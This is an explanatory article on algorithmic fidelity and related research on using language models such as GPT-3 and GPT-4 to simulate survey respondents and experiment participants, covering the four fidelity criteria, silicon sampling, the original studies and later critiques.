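# Algorithmic fidelity: Lisa P. Argyle and coauthors' test for simulating human opinion with language models

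## What algorithmic fidelity means and how it is meant to be judged

Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, mirrors the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context found in a range of human subpopulations. If a model has enough of it, a researcher could describe people to it one at a time, have it answer a survey question as each of them, and treat the combined answers as a rough stand-in for those of real people.

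*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues) introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" in a September 2022 preprint. Political scientists Lisa P. Argyle, Ethan Busby and Joshua Gubler wrote it with computer scientists Nancy Fulda, Christopher Rytting and David Wingate, all at Brigham Young University in Utah. The journal version appeared in *Political Analysis* in February 2023. The paper has become one of the most cited in its area. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, puts its citations at more than 1,300.

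Argyle and colleagues started from the biases that language models pick up from human-written text. They proposed that a model contains many biases, each tied to some group of people, and that a researcher can choose which one appears in its output. Most discussion of "algorithmic bias" instead treats bias as a single fault of the whole model, to be measured and then reduced. A model's ability to sound like an angry partisan, which is a problem for an engineer building a chatbot, might be a useful research tool for someone who studies angry partisans.

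### From next-word probabilities to a simulated respondent

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of token xₙ given all the tokens before it is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). To produce text, the program draws one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and repeats. Because each draw is random, the same opening can lead to different continuations.

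Conditioning means giving a model text that changes which continuations are probable, without retraining the model. In Argyle and colleagues' example, "home" is a likely continuation of "Can you come" and "bananas" is a very unlikely one. Replacing "come" with "eat" makes "bananas" the more likely of the two. A description of a person works the same way. After "Politically, I am a strong Republican", a sentence that begins "In 2016, I voted for" becomes more likely to end in "Trump".

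Argyle and colleagues based their descriptions, called backstories, on real people's survey answers. They wrote each respondent's answers into a template of short first-person sentences about traits such as ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, leaving out the sentence for any question the respondent had skipped. This loses some detail. In one template, a respondent aged 45 is "old", and one with an income of $40,000 is "poor". Each backstory yields one simulated respondent, and the full set of responses makes up a silicon sample.

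The kind of model also matters. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes four of the original six authors, distinguishes base models from aligned ones. A base model has learned only to predict text, and its probabilities tend to follow the statistics of that text, including its ugly parts. An aligned model has been trained further on examples of instructions properly followed and harmful requests refused, and then steered towards the answers that human raters prefer. Given an instruction, a base model may write more instructions, whereas an aligned model will usually carry it out. But alignment also pulls the output away from the distribution of the original text and tends to make it less varied, which is a drawback for researchers who want to reproduce that distribution.

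Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Lyman and colleagues describe the version in that study as an early base model with little alignment training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) points out that researchers now use aligned models for nearly all simulation work, on the unstated assumption that alignment doesn't make the models less like people.

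### What the definition covers

Argyle and her coauthors use "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how closely the "complex patterns of relationships between ideas, attitudes, and socio-cultural contexts" in a model match those in human groups. Because the definition concerns relationships, a model could produce every opinion found in the United States, each at about the right frequency, and still have low fidelity if it attached those opinions to the wrong people or combined them in ways that real people don't.

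In defining algorithmic fidelity, Argyle and colleagues assume that a model's output reflects a mixture of many probability distributions, and that a well-chosen backstory selects among them. The same model should therefore produce text hostile to Republicans under one backstory and to Democrats under another. It should also be able to simulate people who belong to two groups, such as Black immigrants or female Republicans, whose views are not just an average of those groups' views.

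Argyle and coauthors also attribute the human-like output to human-like associations between concepts inside the model. That is much harder to check. Their four criteria all concern generated responses, so a model could meet them without anyone examining its inner workings. At least one later paper, *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), omits the internal associations and defines algorithmic fidelity by how far a model's outputs reflect the beliefs and attitudes of the groups it simulates.

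Argyle and colleagues do not claim that a model can simulate a particular individual. Even a model that is exactly right about a group can often be wrong about its members. Suppose 70 percent of the people who share some backstory voted Republican, and a model gives "Republican" a probability of exactly 0.7. If the program draws one answer for one of these people, the chance that it matches that person's real vote is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. The draw would be wrong for 42 people in 100, and no improvement in the model's knowledge of the group would change that. For this reason, Argyle and colleagues left individual matches out of their most demanding test and compared distributions instead.

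### The four criteria

Argyle and colleagues say that a model must, at a minimum, give repeated and consistent evidence of meeting four criteria to have enough fidelity for social science.

The Social Science Turing Test requires generated responses to be indistinguishable from human texts of the same kind. It is named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a human's. For example, when a survey asks for four words describing Democrats, the response "Liberal, young, urban, idealistic" passes if readers cannot pick it out from a pile of lists written by people. An aligned model clearly failed in one response that Lyman and colleagues collected, where it thanked the user for being honest and then described itself as a respectful AI.

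Under Backward Continuity, someone who sees only the response should be able to infer important parts of the backstory. If the backstory describes a strong Republican and the four words are "socialist, naive, godless, elitist", most readers will guess the party correctly. "People, voters, citizens, Americans" fails because readers can't infer anything about the person from it, although it might well pass the Turing test, since plenty of human respondents give equally bland answers.

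Forward Continuity requires the response to follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. If the prompt is a mock interview that ends by asking whether the respondent ever attends religious services, yes or no, then either "yes" or "no" passes, but "Tuesday" or a short lecture on religious tolerance fails. Lyman and colleagues also count a refusal to answer as a failure of Forward Continuity.

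Pattern Correspondence requires the same relationships between variables to appear in both human and simulated data, so it cannot be judged from a single response. Suppose that in a human survey 60 percent of churchgoers and 35 percent of everyone else call themselves conservative. A silicon sample with 58 and 37 percent passes on any reasonable reading. One with 48 percent in both groups fails because the relationship has vanished. One with 95 and 5 percent also fails, though this is easier to miss because the direction of the relationship is right.

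That last case also shows that the criteria can conflict. If every simulated churchgoer is a caricature, readers will guess the backstory more easily, and the model will do better on Backward Continuity as it gets worse on Pattern Correspondence. Pattern Correspondence deserves the most weight of the four because it is closest to the definition of algorithmic fidelity.

Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for passing and prescribe no particular statistic, because they think the right measure depends on the structure of the data and the standards of the discipline. They ask for repeated support across several data sources, different measures and many groups. A shortfall on one criterion lowers confidence in the model, and shortfalls on more than one lower it further.

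This position is defensible because four-word lists and vote choices need different statistics, and a single cut-off for both would be arbitrary. But it leaves each researcher to choose the groups to compare, the measure, the distance that counts as close, the model and the wording of the prompts. Cummins repeated the original paper's hardest test of Pattern Correspondence on 500 respondents from the same survey, using 66 different set-ups that a researcher could have defended. They varied in model, settings, prompt format and amount of background information. Of these, 53 gave enough usable output to analyse. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. A researcher could have tried a dozen set-ups and reported only the best without breaking any rule set out in 2022.

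Success on one measure also does not reliably carry over to another. In a separate test with two psychological scales, Cummins found that set-ups that ranked people more accurately on one scale, belief in a just world, tended to make somewhat larger errors in the correlation between the two scales.

The original team has since moved towards stricter practice. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers state before a study what they want to infer and what standard the model must meet, and that they validate the model in every study. Setting the standard in advance stops researchers from choosing it after seeing the results, but doesn't settle how high it should be. Lyman and colleagues say they are defending the need for criteria, not these four in particular.

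### Silicon sampling, and why a correct total proves little

A model that reproduced the views of every group could still get the views of the country as a whole wrong, because the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any electorate. Argyle and colleagues propose silicon sampling to correct for this.

Call a person's vote V and their backstory B. A model's output implies a joint distribution over the two, which splits into two factors:

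P(V, B) = P(V | B) × P(B)

The factor P(V | B) is the probability of a vote given a backstory: how people of this kind vote. The factor P(B) is how common people of this kind are, and in a model it reflects the text the model learned from. Silicon sampling throws away the model's P(B) and substitutes the population's. Summing over all backstories then gives the estimated vote:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B), from the model, × P(B), from the population

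In practice, researchers avoid the multiplication by prompting the model with each backstory from a nationally representative survey, such as the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. If a fifth of the survey's respondents are rural, a fifth of the silicon sample will be too.

Suppose there are only two kinds of voter, and the model gives rural voters a 0.7 probability of voting Republican and urban voters 0.3. If 20 percent of the text it learned from came from rural voters and 80 percent from urban ones, the overall figure would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. If the real electorate is split evenly, the corrected figure is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. The twelve-point difference comes entirely from the mix of voters.

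Now assume that 0.7 and 0.3 are also the true values, and put some worse models (equally invented) beside the first.

| Invented model | Republican, rural | Republican, urban | Total at 20/80 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Shifted | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the evenly split electorate, the flat and reversed models both match the total exactly, even though the flat model contains no information about the difference between town and country and the reversed model has every voter's leanings backwards. A researcher who checked only the marginal distribution, the overall split of answers to one question, could not tell either of them from the faithful model, so a correct total does not prove algorithmic fidelity.

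The shifted model, by contrast, has a total that is ten points too low but preserves the 40-point gap between rural and urban voters, so it might still suit someone who wants to study that gap. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern. It answered "male" for 76 percent of respondents in a sample that was 48 percent male, but the associations between gender and most other answers stayed close to the human ones.

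Reweighting can correct the mix of people but not a wrong P(V | B). Even with a perfectly representative set of backstories, the flat model will still return 0.50 for everyone. Similarly, a model that learned from text up to 2019 will give a new sample of voters the attitudes it found in that text, unless the backstories describe what has changed since. Argyle and colleagues accept the general point. Their formula works as long as the model has P(V | B) about right, and they write that being able to draw on a model's many distributions does not guarantee that those distributions represent anyone faithfully.

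Checking a model's algorithmic fidelity requires human data on the same groups, which silicon samples were supposed to save researchers from collecting. Argyle and coauthors therefore propose checking fidelity one domain at a time. Once a model's fidelity has been established in American politics, for example, a researcher could use it to try out question wordings or look for relationships worth testing before paying for human respondents. They give no rule for deciding where one domain ends and the next begins.

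## The three GPT-3 studies of American political opinion

Argyle and colleagues supported their proposal with three studies of American politics using the largest version of GPT-3. In each, they compared a silicon sample's answers with those of the survey respondents whose details its backstories were based on. The results may not hold for the aligned models that researchers mostly use now.

### Four words about each party

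In Study 1, Argyle and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 describes Democrats and Republicans as people do. The human answers came from Pigeonholing Partisans, a survey published in 2019 by Rothschild, Howat, Shafranek and Busby, in which Americans listed four words describing each party's supporters. Argyle and colleagues took the 2,107 respondents who had given their party, ethnicity, gender, income and age, wrote a backstory for each, and had GPT-3 produce the same two lists. For a young, white, upper-class man who was a strong Republican, GPT-3's words for Democrats were "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". After dropping unusable answers, the team had 3,592 human lists and 4,083 from GPT-3.

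They then hired 2,873 people through an online survey platform to judge these 7,675 lists without knowing their source. Each evaluator read eight lists, guessed the writer's party and rated the content, then read eight more and guessed whether a person or a computer had written each one.

The second task was the Social Science Turing Test. Evaluators judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the GPT-3 lists to be human-written, a difference easily explained by chance. GPT-3's lists were longer, at 7.8 words on average against 4.5, because it more often wrote phrases. Lists of a few words offer little opportunity for mistakes, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 could pass with an essay or a long interview.

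To test Backward Continuity, evaluators guessed whether each list's writer was a Republican, Democrat or Independent. They guessed correctly for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of the GPT-3 lists, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. GPT-3's lists therefore contained clear signs of the writer's party, but weaker ones than the human lists did.

Both figures are regression predictions for a white Democratic woman of average age and income. In the same regression, evaluators' success rate is 9.7 percentage points lower for Republican writers than for Democrats, and 28.5 points lower for Independents. This implies a success rate of about 24 percent for lists GPT-3 wrote as an Independent, which is worse than random guessing, although the estimate depends on the assumption that the party gaps are the same for human and GPT-3 lists.

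The content ratings give early evidence on Pattern Correspondence. Evaluators found personality traits in 72.6 percent of human lists and 66.8 percent of GPT-3 lists, and rated 38.6 percent of human lists and 39.9 percent of GPT-3 lists as extreme. GPT-3 mentioned social groups about eight percentage points more often. Overall, its lists were positive almost exactly as often as the human lists, but some larger errors cancel out in that total. When liberals described Democrats, GPT-3's lists were about ten points less likely to be positive than the human lists. For people at the midpoint of the ideological scale, GPT-3's lists were about nine points more likely to be positive. Lyman and colleagues later gave the task to 12 newer models, with mixed results.

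### Votes in three presidential elections

Study 2 replaces free text with a choice between two candidates, using ANES respondents from 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each backstory gives up to ten facts: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discusses politics, feelings about the American flag, and home state. The last two were not available for 2020. Each backstory ends with an unfinished sentence about whom the person voted for.

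In this study, Argyle and colleagues used the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to possible next tokens instead of having it write an answer. They added up the probabilities of tokens that pointed to the Republican candidate (such as "Trump", "Donald" and "conservative"), did the same for the Democrat, and rescaled the two sums to add up to 1. The resulting probability of a vote for Trump in 2016 was 96 percent for a 29-year-old white churchgoer from Louisiana who was a strong Republican, and 75 percent for a 45-year-old moderate from Texas who leaned Republican.

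The team counts the results as support for both Pattern Correspondence and Forward Continuity. The support for Forward Continuity is weak because the method ignores every token outside the two sets. If a model gave most of its probability to irrelevant words, the method would still record a vote for one of the two candidates.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Tetrachoric correlation | Votes that match | Correlation, pure independents |
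|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.90 | 85% | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | 0.92 | 87% | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | 0.94 | 89% | 0.02 |

The Republican candidate's share of the simulated vote differs from his share among ANES respondents by 1.3 points in 2012, 4.5 in 2016 and 6.0 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues call these errors relatively small, but they are large enough to reverse a trend. Between 2016 and 2020, Trump's share fell by 6.5 points among ANES respondents but rose by 4 points in the simulated vote.

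To compare the votes person by person, the team counted any probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote and then calculated a tetrachoric correlation. This statistic assumes that each yes-or-no answer depends on a hidden continuous scale, here how strongly someone leans Republican, and that the answer is yes above a certain cut-off. It also assumes that the hidden scales for the human and GPT-3 answers follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve). It estimates how strongly the two scales must correlate to produce the observed matches and mismatches. A value of 1 means perfect correspondence and 0 means none.

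If both sources split evenly between the candidates, a correlation of r implies this share of matching votes:

share matching = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.90, the result is 86 percent, close to the 85 percent the team found for the 2012 election. Even with a correlation that high, GPT-3 predicts about one vote in seven incorrectly.

GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between groups. It matched the votes of 97 percent of strong partisans in all three years, but only 74 percent of weak partisans in 2012 and 2016. It also matched 97 percent of Black respondents in 2012, but nearly all of them voted for Obama, so always predicting Obama would also have done well. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31 for this group.

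GPT-3 clearly failed to predict the votes of pure independents, who lean towards neither party. It matched 59, 62 and 53 percent of their votes in the three elections, where a coin toss would match about half. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict, since they know and care less about politics and are more torn between the candidates. That is fair, but GPT-3 would fail in the same way if it relied mainly on the party named in the backstory, which doesn't help predict the vote of someone who has no party.

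### How much the vote predictions depend on party

In an ablation analysis in the paper's supplement, the team repeated the 2016 test with parts of the backstory removed. GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology alone, and party was the better predictor. When the team removed both, the other eight facts together still predicted votes better than any single fact did. Adding some facts, such as home state, slightly reduced accuracy.

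So GPT-3 did combine several facts about a person, but it is less clear how much this improved its predictions over using party alone. The natural comparison is a rule that predicts a Clinton vote for every Democrat and Democratic leaner and a Trump vote for every Republican and Republican leaner. Argyle and colleagues do not report this comparison. Without it, a correlation of 0.92 could reflect detailed knowledge of American voters or little more than the knowledge that people usually vote for their own party's candidate.

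The task also seems to have been fairly easy. In their comparison of language models, a freely available model from the GPT-Neo family with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) performed about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Only the 2020 election tests GPT-3 on a result that came after its training text, which ended in 2019 and could include reports and analysis of the 2012 and 2016 results. The correlation was the highest of the three that year, but the 2020 prompt also stated that Trump was the Republican candidate and Biden the Democratic one. With a party in the backstory and a party beside each name, GPT-3 could get most votes right by matching labels. The result shows that party loyalty learned from older text still predicted votes one election later, but not that GPT-3 could follow changes in opinion after 2019. The wrong trend in Trump's share suggests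 that it couldn't.

### Eleven answers to predict a twelfth

Study 3 goes beyond voting and is the team's most demanding test of Pattern Correspondence. Argyle and colleagues took twelve questions from the 2016 ANES and wrote a mock interview for each of 4,270 respondents. Each interview included the person's real answers to eleven questions and left the twelfth for GPT-3 to answer. They repeated this for every question, using more than 50,000 prompts in total. GPT-3 gave one of the permitted answers at least 85 percent of the time on every question, which is better evidence of Forward Continuity than Study 2 offers. For the analysis, they kept the roughly 1,780 respondents with complete answers from both the ANES and GPT-3, and combined turnout and vote choice, leaving eleven variables.

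The team measured the link between each pair of variables with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when one answer reveals nothing about the other, to 1, when it reveals everything:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the table of answers differs from what we would expect if the two questions were unrelated, n is the number of people, and k is the number of answer options in the question with fewer options. If 60 percent of churchgoers and 35 percent of an equal number of non-churchgoers call themselves conservative, V is about 0.25.

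V measures the strength of a relationship but not its direction, so it would still be 0.25 if the two percentages were swapped. A model could therefore match the human value while making churchgoers the less conservative group. Study 2 provides a partial check for this error in voting, but Study 3's main statistic cannot detect it in the other relationships.

The human V exceeded GPT-3's by 0.026 on average, which understates the mismatch because positive and negative gaps cancel. Individual gaps ranged from −0.17 to 0.24. The average absolute gap in the published values is about 0.055, roughly a third of the average human V of 0.16. The pairs below include some of the best and worst matches.

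| Human answer in the prompt | Answer from GPT-3 | V, human data | V, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 2016 vote | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Ideology | Party | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Gender | Ideology | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Interest in politics | Discusses politics | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Ideology | Attends church | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Discusses politics | Attends church | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-3 reproduced the strong links among party, ideology and vote, but made them somewhat too weak. It captured little of the link between interest in politics and discussing it, one of the strongest in the survey. It also produced a link between discussing politics and going to church that hardly exists among the human respondents.

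Some of the close matches may also mean very little. All the V values involving age in the human data lie between 0.18 and 0.24. If the team entered age in single years, as the published ranges suggest, there were up to 73 age categories for about 1,780 people. With so many small categories, chance would produce a V of about 0.20 between age and an unrelated variable. The human and simulated values for age would then be close even if GPT-3 had learned nothing about it. Without the pairs involving age, the average gap rises to about 0.064.

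GPT-3's overall distribution of answers was often far from the human one. It answered "someone else" for about half of the people it predicted had voted in 2016, while a tenth of the human voters gave that answer. It predicted a graduate degree for almost nobody, though about a fifth of the respondents had one. The vote shares in Study 2 were much closer, partly because the format allowed only two candidates.

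Another difficulty is that each GPT-3 value in the main analysis combines real data with simulated answers. To measure the link between party and vote, for example, the team told GPT-3 each person's real party in the prompt, then paired that party with GPT-3's answer about the vote. In the supplement, Argyle and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis using GPT-3's answers for both variables, and they report a highly similar pattern with some extra noise.

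This check rules out the possibility that the match came simply from using human data for one variable in each pair. But every simulated answer came from a prompt containing up to eleven real answers from the same person. The prompt for a person's vote included their real party, and the prompt for their party included their real vote. The complete synthetic dataset therefore depends on a detailed human survey, and it cannot show how well GPT-3 would reproduce these relationships from a few demographic facts.

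The team also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly GPT-3 chooses tokens. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the mean difference only from 0.026 to 0.029. At a temperature close to zero, where GPT-3 nearly always gives its most probable answer, it labelled every respondent white.

### Cheap pilot studies, and the risk of manipulation

Argyle and colleagues suggest that researchers could use silicon samples to try out question wordings, look for relationships, choose between measures and plan the analysis before they collect human data. A researcher with only Study 1's simulated lists would have learned that people describe partisans mostly by their traits, and could have designed a survey around that. The final run of Study 1 cost $29 on GPT-3. Study 2 cost $75, and Study 3, with its long interviews, cost $1,428.

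Evidence of this quality is suitable for pilot studies, because human data can later correct a false lead. Missed leads are a bigger problem. Someone who used Study 3 to decide what to investigate might have dropped the link between interest in politics and discussing it, and later surveys wouldn't reveal the mistake unless they asked about both. In 2025 Argyle and colleagues cautioned that a language model's success on one task doesn't guarantee success on a similar one, so researchers can't rely on it as they would on a published proof for a statistical method.

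The 2023 article goes slightly beyond recommending such models for piloting and says that researchers can use them "in the absence of human data". Busby was more cautious in the university's announcement, *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next election?* (2023), where he said that surveys of artificial personas should not replace surveys of real people and that experts needed to agree on ethical limits for the method.

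The team also warned that a model that can predict how particular groups respond could be used to target those groups with misinformation, manipulation or fraud. They expected private actors to use the models this way whatever academics did, and argued that open research, accountable to the community, would be essential for recognising and preventing the abuse.

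## Simulated experiments: Aher and coauthors, and Horton's homo silicus

While Argyle and colleagues were simulating survey answers, other researchers were trying to simulate experiments, in which people make choices under conditions the researcher controls. In August 2022, a month before Argyle's team posted their preprint, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai posted *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, which they revised in July 2023. John Horton, an economist at MIT, posted *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* in January 2023.

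Aher and colleagues describe Argyle's paper as "concurrent work", which fits the dates. They developed their method independently rather than by applying algorithmic fidelity. Horton cites both papers and names Aher's as the closest to his own. He credits Argyle's team with the point that one model can take on many personas that respond realistically, and uses this point to answer the worry that poor training text must produce poor simulations. In a February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning keep this credit in a footnote. Neither version uses the phrase "algorithmic fidelity", so Horton credits Argyle's team for the use of personas, but not for the definition or its four criteria.

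### Turing Experiments

Aher and colleagues define a Turing Experiment as one in which a model simulates a whole sample of study participants and the researcher compares the results with those from real people. Alan Turing's original test required a program to pass as only one person. The simulated participants differ only in title and surname, such as "Ms. Huang" or "Mr. Wagner", which is much less detail than Argyle's backstories provide. The team took 100 surnames from each of five racial groups in US census data and combined them with "Mr." and "Ms." to make 1,000 participants.

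A program inserts each name into an account of the experiment and has the model continue it. If the permitted answers to a prompt s are c₁, …, cₖ, the team calculates:

Z = Σ p(cⱼ | s)

probability of answer i = p(cᵢ | s) / Z

Z, the validity rate, is the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers. Argyle's team rescaled vote probabilities in much the same way, but Aher and colleagues also reworded the prompt until Z was close to 1 before looking at the outcomes. This makes it harder for a researcher to pick the wording that produces the result they want, although they could still choose among several wordings that all bring Z close to 1.

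Aher and coauthors simulated four classic studies with GPT models of different sizes. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject unfair offers, even though accepting would leave them better off. Across 10,000 pairs of names, the largest of the five models tested on this game almost always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

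The names also affected the largest model's answers. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 percent of the time. Aher and colleagues note that human studies of gender in this game have not consistently found such differences. The model may therefore be reproducing a stereotype, and its consistency from one offer to the next is not evidence against that.

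Only the largest model reproduced people's difficulty with garden path sentences, which are grammatical but easy to misread, such as "The old man the boat". In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, an experimenter told participants to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated ones. Milgram's sample was so small that chance could easily explain the gap between 65 and 75 percent, and the comparison could easily have missed a moderate error in the model.

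All of these studies are famous, and the models had almost certainly learned from descriptions of them. Aher and colleagues therefore wrote new garden path sentences, a new obedience scenario and new general-knowledge questions, though no new version of the Ultimatum Game. The new material rules out word-for-word recall, but a model could still have learned the general finding of Milgram's experiment from textbooks and be applying it to any similar story.

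The fourth study concerned the "wisdom of crowds". When many people guess a quantity, such as the number of bones in the human body, their guesses vary widely but the median is often close to the truth. This variation disappeared in the newer models. Most of one model's simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including one about the melting point of aluminium (660°C). Aher and colleagues call this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspect that alignment training caused it, because it seemed to be absent from earlier models. They later asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old imagining a trip to the moon, and the child worked out that the drive would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

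Aher and colleagues also suggest that experiments may be harder to simulate than surveys, because the internet is full of text linking political opinions to demographic traits, whereas people's actions sometimes contradict what they say. This is plausible, but a Turing Experiment doesn't observe actions either. The model only continues a written account of what a participant such as Ms. Huang did. Text about classic experiments is also plentiful. A proper test would require the same models to simulate both surveys and experiments that are unfamiliar to them.

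### Homo silicus as a tool of theory

Economists often ask what *homo economicus*, the rational agent of their theories, would do in a situation, and compare the answer with what real people did. Horton proposes using a language model, which he calls *homo silicus*, in the same way. A researcher gives the model money, information and preferences, puts it in a scenario and observes its choices. Horton considers this closer to theory than to data collection, because researchers use the results to decide what to look for and must then confirm it with human data.

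The revision's main example comes from experiments that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. In their dictator games, one player chooses between two divisions of money and the other has no say. In one game, the chooser gets 400 either way and decides whether the other player gets 400 or 750. Of the human choosers, 31 percent picked the equal division. Models without a persona did not reproduce this mixture of preferences. Some tended to choose the largest total, while others tended to be selfish.

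Horton and colleagues then created three personas: one that cared only about fairness, one only about the total payoff and one only about its own payoff. They found the mixture of personas that best matched human choices in the simple games and used it to predict choices in more complicated two-stage games. The mixture's mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas.

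This tested generalisation because the instructions no longer determined the answer. In one two-stage game, the first player can take a guaranteed 500 or let the second player decide whether the first gets 800 or nothing. Even a first player that cares only about its own payoff has to predict what the second will do.

Even so, 0.094 is a large error. If this is the error in the share of players choosing an option, the typical miss was about 31 percentage points, down from 43. The human shares in four of the simple games were 31, 78, 100 and 52 percent, and guessing 50 percent each time would have given a mean squared error of 0.091 on those four. The personas clearly helped, but the models predicted poorly without them.

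Horton and colleagues see flexibility as the main advantage over conventional theory. Charness and Rabin's own model treats a player's satisfaction as a weighted sum of the two payoffs:

U = w × (other player's payoff) + (1 − w) × (own payoff)

The weight w depends on which player is ahead. If the researcher learns that half the players are friends, or wants to add a third player, this formula needs new assumptions and new estimates. With a language model, the researcher can describe the change in the prompt. But unlike the formula, the way the model uses this description is hidden.

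These personas also differ from Argyle's backstories. "You only care about your own payoff" is a rule, and a reader can check whether the model's choices follow it. A prompt such as "respond as a 30-year-old male" works only if the model has already learned how age and sex affect the choice. Horton and colleagues suspect that demographic prompts often produce caricatures for this reason. They report that giving agents hobbies or favourite TV shows did little to improve predictions in Charness and Rabin's games.

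Their own political personas illustrate the problem. They asked GPT-4 how fair it was for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, giving it one of six political identities each time. In about half the combinations of identity and price, all 100 answers were the same, far more agreement than one would expect among real liberals or conservatives. On a four-point scale, liberal agents rated the price rises 0.73 points less fair than moderates did in English, but 0.12 points fairer when the team translated the prompt into ten other languages. This is probably because "liberal" means favourable to free markets in many languages.

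Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, and he and his two coauthors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which hosts their simulation code and the documentation for their free software.

### Three different standards of success

Argyle's team want a model to match the attitudes of particular groups and the relationships between those attitudes. Aher's team want it to match what happens in an experiment when the conditions change. Horton wants predictions useful enough to guide research, even if the model is wrong in many other ways.

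A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40 to 45 percent among Republicans and from 70 to 75 percent among Democrats. A model that predicts a rise from 55 to 60 percent in both parties gets the message's effect exactly right but misses the difference between the parties. It would do well in a Turing Experiment and fail Pattern Correspondence. Horton might still find it useful for choosing between messages.

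### Predicting the results of 70 experiments

The largest of these tests, reported in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), concerns experimental effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a range of Americans would respond under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect.

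The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation was also high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, which is much better evidence against memorisation than rewording a famous experiment. The correlation was lower in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

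GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, says the predictions were about twice the real size. A correlation cannot reveal this error, because it stays the same if every prediction doubles. The error matters for planning a study, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who expected an effect twice as large as the real one would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

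Ranking treatments is a more promising use, and Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. But accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples, so a good overall correlation doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for every group. The ability to rank messages also supports Argyle's warning about misuse. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that even a model that refuses to write such posts might help someone select the most harmful ones.

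### From known results to new ones

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) criticise both Argyle's and Aher's teams for treating success on known studies as grounds for replacing people in new ones. Drawing on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and others, they set out two conditions that would justify the substitution. First, the model's training data must not contain the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise, unless the researcher has sampled those scenarios in a way that accounts for this. Second, replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change the averages used to calculate the result.

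A model can be accurate and still violate the latter condition. Let Z be 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, and let ε be the model's error in predicting how much each person donates to a charity. If a researcher uses the simulated donations to estimate the gap between the parties, the bias is:

bias = E[ε | Z = 1] − E[ε | Z = 0]

Suppose the model overestimates Democrats' donations by $1 on average and underestimates Republicans' by $1. With equal numbers in each party, the average error is zero, but the estimated gap between the parties is wrong by $2. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90 percent accurate produced a bias of roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

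This objection applies directly to Pattern Correspondence. It also applies to experiments if Z stands for the treatment instead of the party. GPT-4's inflated effects in the *Nature* study are this kind of bias, and they occurred despite a high correlation.

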